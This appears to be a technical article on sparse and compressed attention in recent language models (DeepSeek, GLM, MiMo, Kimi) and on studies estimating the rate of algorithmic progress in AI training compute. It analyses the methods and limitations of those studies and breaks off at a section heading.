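At 65,536 tokens, a query reads about 4,096 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones, for a total of 5,632 entries instead of 65,536, or 11.6 times fewer. The number of selected and recent tokens stays fixed, but the number of summaries grows with the length of the text. The compute needed to read the summaries across a whole prompt therefore still grows quadratically, though it is about 16 times less than full attention requires.

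### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) selects individual tokens instead of blocks. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains, each layer has a small extra network, the "lightning indexer", that scores how relevant each earlier token s is to the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · k_s)

Each indexer head j has its own query qⱼ and weight wⱼ, while all heads share one key per token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If two heads have weights of 1 and 0.5, a token with dot products of 3 and −2 scores 3, and a token with dot products of 1 and 2 scores 2. The layer then runs ordinary attention on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

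DeepSeek added DSA to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, in two stages. It first froze the model and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to reproduce the main attention weights summed over all heads. It then turned on token selection and trained the model and indexer together on another 943.7 billion tokens.

The main attention now costs an amount proportional to nk for a text of n tokens, where k is the number of selected tokens. The indexer still compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost remains proportional to n². If scoring a token costs a fraction r of what attending to it costs, the last token's cost relative to full attention is

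r + k/n

*IndexCache* (2026) describes the indexer as an order of magnitude cheaper than the main attention. With r at 0.1 and k at 2,048:

| Context | Indexer | Selected attention | Total | Speedup of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10% | 50% | 60% | 1.7× |
| 16,384 | 10% | 12.5% | 22.5% | 4.4× |
| 131,072 | 10% | 1.6% | 11.6% | 8.6× |
| 1,048,576 | 10% | 0.2% | 10.2% | 9.8× |

The speedup cannot exceed 1/r, which is 10 here, however long the text is. Below 2,048 tokens, the layer selects every token, so the indexer only adds computation. DeepSeek wrote a separate mode for processing short prompts.

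Later work has therefore concentrated on the indexer. *IndexCache* reuses one layer's selection in other layers. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tested this on V3.2. Keeping an indexer in a quarter of the layers lowered scores on three long-context benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Keeping one in every 32nd layer lowered one of these scores by 29.8 points, or by 5.2 after extra training. *AttentionIndex* (2026) instead replaces the search through every key with an approximate search.

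### Quality after switching to sparse attention

DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality from sparse attention. Users rated V3.2-Exp, the experimental release with DSA, close to V3.1-Terminus, and it scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts. The two models had the same post-training, but V3.2-Exp had trained on nearly a trillion additional tokens, which could have offset a small loss from sparsity.

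Zhipu's comparison used much less extra training, 20 billion tokens. These are the scores of GLM-5's base model at 128K tokens:

| Test | MLA | MLA with DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Finding several items, several questions | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding several values for one item | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| SQuAD (answering questions from a passage) | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| HotpotQA (combining several passages) | 66.3 | 63.0 |

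In a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, training only the indexer lowered the RULER score at 128K from 79.2 to 71.4. Joint training on 150 billion tokens brought it back to within 0.4 points of the original.

DSA keeps distant tokens in the cache, but a query reads only 2,048 of the cached tokens, so a fact that the indexer ranks too low has no effect on that layer's output. *GLM-5* overstates this when it calls DSA "lossless by construction" because no distant tokens are discarded. The measured losses are small because the indexer usually ranks tokens well.

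### DeepSeek-V4 compresses before it selects

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models with million-token contexts that alternate two kinds of attention layer. Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) uses learned weights to merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens into one entry for every 4 tokens. An indexer then selects 1,024 of these entries in the larger model, V4-Pro, and 512 in V4-Flash. Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) keeps one entry for every 128 tokens and attends to all of them. Both kinds of layer also attend to the last 128 tokens uncompressed, partly because a token can't otherwise attend to the unfinished block it belongs to.

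DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's FLOPs per generated token and 10% of its cache. A rough count shows where the saving in FLOPs comes from. It assumes 61 layers and 128 attention heads in both models and the same indexer dimensions, 64 heads of 128 numbers. FLOPs are in billions per generated token:

| | V3.2 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by parameters | 74 | 98 |
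| Indexer | 999 | 123 |
| Main attention | 35 | 74 |
| Total | 1,108 | 295 |

V4-Pro's total is 27% of V3.2's, in line with DeepSeek's estimate. At this length the indexer, the part of DSA that is still quadratic, would account for 90% of V3.2's arithmetic. V4-Pro cuts the indexer's arithmetic to an eighth by scoring a quarter as many entries in about half as many layers. The V3.2 column is hypothetical, since DeepSeek had extended that model's context only to 128K.

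DeepSeek also stores most of V4's cache at one byte per number or less. It estimates that, at a million tokens, V4's cache is about 2% the size of the cache for a model using GQA with 8 KV heads of dimension 128 and two-byte numbers. Compression alone would reduce it to about 4%, and the lower precision roughly halves that.

### What the 2026 models use

| Model | Layers with access to the whole text | Other layers | Longest context |
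|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | MLA with DSA in every layer | none | 200K |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 CSA, 31 HCA | none | 1M |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 10 GQA with 8 KV heads | 60 with 128-token windows | 1M |
| Kimi K3 | 24 gated MLA | 69 Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | 1M |

"Gated" means Kimi K3 multiplies the output of attention by a factor computed from the input (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). These layers also have a small cache because they use MLA.

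Xiaomi's design is simpler than DeepSeek's but needs more memory. The settings in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) imply that the ten global layers of MiMo-V2.6-Pro store 25,600 numbers per token, compared with about 4,900 for V4-Pro. At a million tokens and two bytes per number, that is 50 GiB for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and 9.6 GiB for V4-Pro.

All these caches complicate serving. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) says that getting the savings from windows in production "requires substantial engineering effort". If DeepSeek stored V4's uncompressed window entries for every token, they would take up about eight times as much disk space as the compressed entries. A server can instead recompute them when it reuses a stored prompt. Each layer's window covers only 128 tokens, so V4-Pro needs to reprocess at most 128 × 61 = 7,808 tokens, a limit that recurrent layers don't have.

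### Comparison with hybrids

The next table applies these designs to the 80-layer example at 131,072 tokens. It assumes two bytes per stored number, indexer keys of 128 numbers and, for KDA, a state of 128 × 128 numbers per head.

| Design | Stored | Read per new token |
|---|---|---|
| GQA with 8 KV heads | 40 GiB | 40 GiB |
| MLA | 11.3 GiB | 11.3 GiB |
| GQA in a quarter of layers, 128-token windows in the rest | 10.0 GiB | 10.0 GiB |
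| MLA in a quarter of layers, KDA in the rest | 2.9 GiB | 2.9 GiB |
| MLA with DSA | 13.8 GiB | 2.7 GiB |
| CSA and HCA, alternating | 1.6 GiB | 0.4 GiB |

DSA and the KDA hybrid read about the same amount of data, but the hybrid stores only about a fifth as much, so a chip has room for more users. DSA's cache is larger than plain MLA's because it also holds the indexer's keys, which account for most of what DSA reads.

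On exact recall, Zhipu compared windows and recurrent layers directly. It replaced half of the attention layers in its 9-billion-parameter model and trained each version on another 190 billion tokens. RepoQA tests whether a model can find a function in a large body of code. All scores are at 128K tokens:

| Replacement for half the layers | RULER | RepoQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (full attention) | 75.3 | 65.8 |
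| Windows in alternate layers | 44.9 | 39.3 |
| Windows in layers chosen by search | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 64.0 | 56.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet, simplified to reuse existing weights | 67.0 | 58.5 |

Every replacement lost accuracy on both tests, while DSA lost almost none on RULER in GLM-4.7-Flash. This favours sparse attention when converting an existing model. It is weaker evidence about models trained as hybrids from the start, such as NVIDIA's and Moonshot's, which matched or beat full attention on most long-context tests.

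V4's compressed caches are harder to assess. They grow with the text, so the counting argument against fixed-size states doesn't apply, but they no longer hold a separate entry for every distant token. V4-Flash's base model uses about a third as many parameters per token as V3.2's, yet it scored 44.7 on LongBench-V2, a long-context test, compared with 40.2 for the older model. DeepSeek also changed the data and the optimiser, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

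### Speedups of attention and of the whole model

If attention takes up a share a of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole model becomes

1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s)

times as fast. *GLM-5* reports that DSA reduces attention's computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long sequences, and says that this halves the GPU cost at 128K tokens. Even the factor of 2 would halve the total only if attention accounted for all of it. At the 91% share that Deng and colleagues measured in decode for Llama 3.1 8B at this length, the whole model would be 1.8 times as fast. At a share of 8%, it would be only 1.04 times as fast.

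In the rough count for V4-Pro, the indexer and main attention together need 5.2 times fewer FLOPs than in V3.2, while the whole model needs 3.8 times fewer. Neither number is a measured speedup. *DeepSeek-V3.2* comes closer to a measurement by charting costs at each position in the text, based on tests of DeepSeek's actual service. It converts GPU time into dollars at 2 dollars per H800 per hour, so the chart estimates DeepSeek's costs, not the price users pay. DeepSeek describes the end-to-end speedup on long texts as significant, but part of it comes from better-optimised code. The 2.6-fold decoding speedup in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* comes from speculative decoding, not from windows.

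How much compute sparse attention saves in training depends on when developers introduce it. Zhipu added DSA to GLM-5 only after the base model had trained on about 28 trillion tokens, so it saved almost no pretraining compute and mainly reduced the compute needed for later training and serving. DeepSeek also built V3.2 from a model trained with full attention. It trained V4-Flash with dense attention for only the first trillion of its 32 trillion tokens, then switched to sparse attention at a sequence length of 64K, so the savings apply to nearly the whole pretraining run.

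## 2020 to 2024: the first estimates of algorithmic progress

Forecasters usually estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given result falls from year to year, whatever the cause, rather than adding up the savings from individual methods such as FlashAttention or Mamba. They then multiply physical compute by the accumulated gain to get effective compute. Three studies from 2020 to 2024 developed this approach. The last estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months.

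### Matching AlexNet with less compute

AlexNet, a 2012 neural network, set a record on ImageNet, a benchmark in which models label photographs. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later networks needed to match its accuracy. They trained published designs from open-source code until each, like AlexNet, had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs.

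The compute for each network is the FLOPs per image, times the number of images in the training set, times the number of passes through it. AlexNet took 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 and needed half as many FLOPs per image, which makes it 44 times as efficient. At that rate, the compute needed halved about every 16 months over seven years. GoogLeNet, an earlier successor to AlexNet, needed 2.6 times as many FLOPs per image as AlexNet but one-eleventh as many passes, which makes it 4.3 times as efficient.

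The factor of 44 depends on arbitrary choices. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the learning rate fell during training, which often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient but hardly affected their final accuracy. The rate of progress also differed between tasks. In translation, a transformer from 2017 needed 61 times less compute than a recurrent model from 2014, which means the compute needed halved every six months.

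Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the growth in training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency to estimate the growth in effective compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency improved 25-fold up to 2018, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They call this estimate more speculative than their other results and consider 25 probably too low, because their method can only measure progress after some model has reached the target.

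Their measure counts FLOPs, so it leaves out better kernels and higher utilisation. The DawnBench contest shows how much difference these can make. The cost of training a network to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 design, fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, while the FLOPs needed had fallen only 10-fold in four years. Cheaper cloud computing and better chips also contributed to the fall in cost.

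### From reruns to a statistical fit

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that the result depends on the chosen target. Early methods can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, but they may need vastly more to reach a hard one. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a halving time of 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, 6.7 months for 80% and 0.7 months for 88%, counting only a model's first guess. Hernandez and Brown had tried a second, harder target and got nearly the same halving time, 17 months instead of 16. The two findings are compatible, since Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates change little until the target approaches the best accuracy of the time.

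Instead of retraining old networks, Erdil and Besiroglu collected published results for 124 models and fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from compute, data and publication date. Its compute term is

constant + 0.159 × years since 2012 + 0.154 × ln(compute)

Doubling the compute adds 0.154 × 0.693 = 0.107 to this term. Each year of progress adds 0.159, so progress is equivalent to doubling compute every 0.107 ÷ 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about eight months. They repeated the fit on resampled data and report a mean of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

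The equation assumes a constant rate of progress. Erdil and Besiroglu made this assumption because they had too little data to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn that their result isn't evidence that progress was steady.

### Effective parameters and effective data

Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They gathered results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The analysis needed each model's perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size, which were all available for about 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023. To keep a few papers from dominating, the main analysis uses at most three models from each paper, which excludes about 50 of these.

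The perplexities were measured on three collections of text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made from Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss per token, so a model with a loss of 3 has a perplexity of about 20.

The starting point is a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and dataset, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. A, B, α and β are constants.

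Ho and colleagues then replace N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N(Y − Y₀))
D_eff = D × e^(g_D(Y − Y₀))

If g_D is 0.9, for example, training a model on a given amount of data has the same benefit as training a model published one year earlier on e^0.9 ≈ 2.46 times as much. The two growth rates and the other constants are fitted together to match the losses of all the models as closely as possible.

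In practice they set E to zero, because they couldn't estimate it reliably from their data. With E included, the estimated doubling time of effective compute was 8.8 months instead of 8.4. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The version they chose explains about 91% of the variation in these held-out losses.

### From two growth rates to one doubling time

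Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff. Multiplying two exponentials adds their growth rates:

g_C = g_N + g_D

A quantity that grows at rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ g years. The doubling times of effective parameters, data and compute are therefore related by

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

The paper's fitted constants give g_N = 0.004 ÷ 0.068 = 0.059 and g_D = 0.036 ÷ 0.040 = 0.9. Each numerator is the yearly fall in the logarithm of the corresponding loss term, and each denominator is that term's exponent, α or β.

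| | Growth rate | Factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective parameters | 0.059 | 1.06 | 141 months |
| Effective data | 0.900 | 2.46 | 9.2 months |
| Effective compute | 0.959 | 2.61 | 8.7 months |

The formula for doubling times gives the same answer, since 1/141 + 1/9.2 is about 1/8.7. The paper's figure of 8.4 months differs slightly because it is the median over many resampled datasets.

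The data determine the sum of the two growth rates much better than the split between them. Neither rate is statistically significant by itself, and when resampling makes one larger, the other gets smaller. The table therefore doesn't show that nearly all progress was in the use of data.

### How certain the eight months are

Ho and colleagues first published their results in March 2024 and revised the figures for the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The last column converts each median into yearly growth in effective compute.

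| Estimate | Median doubling time | Interval | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, preferred equation | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 (95%) | 2.7 |
| March 2024, ten best equations | 7.8 months | 1.5–17.6 (95%) | 2.9 |
| NeurIPS, preferred equation | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 (90%) | 3.9 |
| NeurIPS, all equations | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 (95%) | 3.0 |

The NeurIPS abstract still gives "approximately every 8 months", but with a much wider range of about 2 to 22 months, labeled a 90% interval. Effective compute would grow by a factor of 1.5 a year at 22 months and by a factor of 64 at 2 months, though Ho and colleagues say there is reason to doubt the fastest estimates.

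The estimate also depends on how repeated data is counted. The main analysis uses the size of the dataset, regardless of how many times the model went through it. Counting every token seen, and dropping the models whose number of passes is unknown, reduces the median to 3.5 months. Keeping those models and assuming one pass gives a median of 9.1 months.

As a simpler check, Ho and colleagues compared the compute of well-known models with that of later models that matched them, much as Hernandez and Brown had done. The halving time was 5.9 months for models at the level of GPT-2, 6.9 for DeepMind's Gopher and 14.9 for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The last figure is slightly above the main result's 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Here again, the estimate depends heavily on which model is the target.

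Eight months was a reasonable central estimate for pre-training up to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists later estimates of three- to fourfold gains a year, which are not far from it. The data can't show whether progress was speeding up. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, it changed a lot if the break came in 2017 but usually only a little if it came in another year.

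### Whether compute or algorithms contributed more

Ho and colleagues estimate that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Together, these gains increased effective compute 22-billion-fold. Physical compute accounts for 58% of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference over nine years. A doubling every 7.5 months gives the factor of 22,000, while 8.4 months would give about 7,400 and 6.1 months about 210,000. Physical compute doubled about every 6 months, so under the preferred equation in the NeurIPS version, algorithms and compute would have grown at almost the same rate. Ho and colleagues also point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000, and that their work isn't compelling evidence that a tiny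 model using every modern technique could match a huge one.

They therefore also divided up the improvement in perplexity itself. The shares depend on which change comes first. Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100, and more compute alone would lower it to 40, better algorithms alone to 70, and both together to 25. If compute comes first, it accounts for 60 points of the improvement and algorithms for 15. If algorithms come first, they account for 30 and compute for 45. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average over the possible orders, which here gives compute 52.5 points (70%) and algorithms 22.5 (30%).

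By this method, larger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the improvement in language models, and algorithms for 5–40%. Erdil and Besiroglu had found that algorithms accounted for 25–70% of the improvement in image recognition. Ho and colleagues say that their analysis only weakly supports the conclusion that compute mattered more than algorithms in language models. Algorithms accounted for about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 one, but only 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. Spending on compute rose sharply around 2018, which would lower the share of algorithms even if they kept improving at the same rate.

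### The transformer and Chinchilla

The equation treats progress as a smooth trend, but Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of two innovations separately. They added a factor for transformers to compare the 103 transformer models with the other 127, which were mostly recurrent networks but included some state-space models. At the same N, D and date, transformers had about 4.6% lower loss. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, this difference corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 46). That is about a fifth of all algorithmic progress in the period, or nearly two years of progress.

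The other innovation, from the same DeepMind paper as the scaling law, was a better way to divide compute between parameters and data. Under its "Chinchilla" rule, models are smaller and trained on more text than Kaplan and colleagues had advised. Ho and colleagues calculated a 1.75-fold gain for models trained with about as much compute as GPT-2 and a 4-fold gain for models the size of Google's PaLM. Their main equation doesn't account for this growth with scale.

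### What the fit assumes

The equation applies a single growth rate to everyone, so all models published on the same date have the same efficiency, whether they come from a leading company or a university group that uses older methods. It can't show how far ahead the leaders are or whether the gap is growing.

In Ho and colleagues' model, the gains are also the same at every scale, so a year of progress multiplies effective compute by 2.7 for both a small recurrent network and GPT-4. They tried equations in which the exponents α and β change over time, which would make gains depend on scale, and found little sign of this. But about 80% of the models whose compute they knew used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOPs, so the data contain little information about larger runs. Ho and colleagues also mention that recurrent networks can be more efficient than transformers at small scales, and that some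 recent methods may not help small models at all.

The formula 6ND for compute omits attention's own arithmetic. The loss fit uses only N, D and the date, so it can't account for differences in context length, such as 512 versus 4,096 tokens.

The estimate covers only pre-training, so it excludes later improvements such as fine-tuning and prompting a model to reason step by step. Within pre-training, it can't separate better algorithms from better data, because anything that changes over time and lowers perplexity counts as progress. In one model with 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data lowered WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. A typical year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change alone equals almost four years of progress. Ho and colleagues expect this difference in training data to have affected only a few models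 in their dataset, including GPT-2.

### Context length

Models predict text better when they can use more of the preceding text, and contexts became longer during these years. Ho and colleagues didn't control for this in the fit, but they estimated the effect in an appendix. They combined two published relationships between context length and loss, one from Llama 2 models and one from Kaplan and colleagues, with rough figures for how context lengths had grown. They estimated that the yearly fall in loss from longer contexts was 10–60% as large as the fall from algorithmic progress.

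If the fit attributes the whole benefit of longer contexts to algorithms, the halving time without that benefit would be between 9 and 21 months instead of 8.4. Longer contexts can reasonably count as algorithmic progress, since methods such as FlashAttention made them practical, but they also take more arithmetic.

Dao and colleagues extended GPT-2 small's context from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, which lowered perplexity by as much as a 1.3-fold increase in compute would, at about the rate given by Kaplan and colleagues' scaling curve. The equivalent increase would be larger on the flatter curve that Ho and colleagues fitted. The longer context also raises the FLOPs per token by 20–30%, depending on whether the output layer is counted. If both runs used the same number of tokens, the gain is 1.3-fold when compute is measured with 6ND, which omits attention's FLOPs, but most of the gain disappears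 when they are included.

The appendix can therefore show roughly how much average loss fell because of longer contexts. The equation omits attention FLOPs and the KV cache, so it can't show how much compute or memory sparse attention or a hybrid saves at a given context length.

Average perplexity is also a poor guide to exact recall. Mamba-2 predicted text about as well as a transformer but failed at exact recall. Ho and colleagues suggest that the ability to handle long texts may be a major result of algorithmic progress, but leave the question to further research. Their data end in 2023, before nearly all the large hybrids and sparse-attention models came out.

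## 2025 and 2026: what produced the measured gains

Ho and colleagues estimated how fast the compute needed for a given loss fell, but their fit doesn't identify the causes. In 2025 and 2026, two groups looked for the causes by training models with old and new methods under the same conditions. One group traced most of the gain to the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with compute, and the other traced most of it to better training data. Both found slower progress than several studies of published models had, and some of those studies estimated gains of tenfold a year or more.

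### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues using the gains from individual improvements. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

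| Older choice | Newer choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU activation in the feed-forward network | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation after each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| SGD optimiser | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine decay | below 1.05 |

Such gains don't simply multiply. The separate gains from changes to activation, position encoding, normalisation and schedule have a product of 3.55, but a transformer with all of them was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. From an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017, to a modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in the car it was built for, so swapping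 parts one at a time makes each new part look too important. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many runs and individual training runs give 2.7.

Published estimates for other innovations give a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying by these factors brings the total to about 76, which is still too small by a factor of 290.

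### A gap that grows with compute

To find out whether the missing gain appears only at larger scales, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. With C as training compute in FLOPs, the best loss at each budget was close to

- modern transformer: 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

where 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster. An LSTM needs 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times to reach 4.4. Setting the two losses equal shows that the gap grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the gap about 2.4 times as large.

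Most later improvements, by contrast, help by roughly the same factor at every size. A transformer with 2017-style components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. In Moonshot's tests, however, the hybrid's advantage over full attention shrank slightly as compute grew.

The gain from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute with the Chinchilla rule also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published scaling laws rather than by training models. Their formula gives a gain of 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7× at 10²³. The calculation assumes that developers followed the older rule before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

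They then extended all these gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and newer components | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. A factor of 6.5 is still missing from the 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it could come from data, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents. (An earlier version of the paper had a gain of more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOPs, which some discussions still quote.)

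At a fixed budget of 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the same innovations give a gain of only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year when budgets grow over time. The difference comes from training larger models, not from additional inventions.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A again to 1,000 has no effect unless T also grows. Under the usual definition of effective compute, A × T, both improvements are tenfold gains.

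The 88% may be too low, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture of experts as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute. One found a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOPs and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰, so their estimates of its size differ.

### The rate depends on the reference model

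If a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method serves as the reference. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year, invents nothing new, and increases compute 4.1-fold each time, the average growth for notable models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the design's gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, while its gain over a transformer without experts would stay at 2. Starting from a gain of 1,000 over the LSTM, chosen only for illustration:

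| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 2,657 | 2 |
| 3 | 4,331 | 2 |

Both columns correctly describe the same models, although the left one shows exponential progress and the right one shows none. An LSTM would keep falling further behind, but that doesn't make the models' design any better than it was in year 0.

Effective compute therefore needs a unit, such as "LSTM FLOPs" or "2023-transformer FLOPs". A forecaster who measures past growth in LSTM FLOPs and applies that rate to today's models assumes that future models will improve on today's as fast as transformers improved on LSTMs, which the data don't guarantee.

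### Far beyond the measured range

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and about 1.2 billion training tokens, so by the 6ND rule its training took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs is 65,000 times as large. The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated even further, because by the fitted formulas an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOPs to match a transformer trained with that budget.

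A small error in the slope matters a lot over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. If they hold the curves to the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860×. If they change only the exponent, it ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×, but the curve then no longer matches the measured losses, so the first test is fairer. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain.

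The LSTM's slope could be wrong for other reasons. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Their sequences were only 128 tokens long, and the LSTM's training signal reached back just 32 tokens. Exponents also differ between studies. The transformer's exponent of 0.093 matches earlier work with the same tokenizer, but DeepMind's Chinchilla study found 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer.

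*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the evidence for scale dependence conclusive. That is fair for the LSTM and the transformer within the measured range, where the gap between them clearly widens with scale. The figure of 3,360 is much less certain and could easily be off by a factor of ten.

### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text, so they couldn't measure the effect of better data. Patel and Han (2026) measured that effect in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, an article from the Dwarkesh Podcast. They chose a public model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had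 linked to. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and much more carefully filtered.

They trained combinations of recipes and collections at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, varying model size at each budget to find the best split between parameters and tokens. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Their "compute multipliers" are compute-equivalent gains at equal OLMES scores.

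At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain over six years (1.51-fold a year), and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain (1.24-fold a year).

Switching both the recipe and the data from 2019 versions to 2025 versions gave a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 12.0 × 3.7 = 44-fold. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because one number for each recipe plus one for each data collection explains 88% of the variation in scores. But compute multipliers clearly don't combine in the same way as scores, so multiplying separate estimates would overstate the total, as it would for the component gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

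The set-up excludes much of what attention research has achieved. Every run used the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens, so no recipe could benefit from handling longer texts. Compute was calculated as 6ND, which omits attention's own arithmetic, about 17% extra in a model with a width of 1,024. Patel and Han note that shrinking the KV cache, as grouped-query attention does, doesn't show up as a compute multiplier either. They think model research contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, through advances such as FlashAttention, sparse attention, mixture of experts and more stable training. A factor of 3.7 for recipes therefore doesn't mean that model research was unimportant.

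The factor of 12.0 for data also may not hold for large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from carefully chosen text. A developer who filtered as strictly for a frontier model would run short of text and have to repeat it many times, which Patel and Han say works worse than using more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until training on unfiltered data is best.

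The measured gains also depend on the benchmark. Models trained on The Pile, which contains scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions, scored lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES mainly tests English web prose. A coding benchmark would have favored different data. Model rankings were also noisy. The GPT-NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2's at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, although it had the lower loss on another text collection. Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate and say the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars.

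### Estimates from published models

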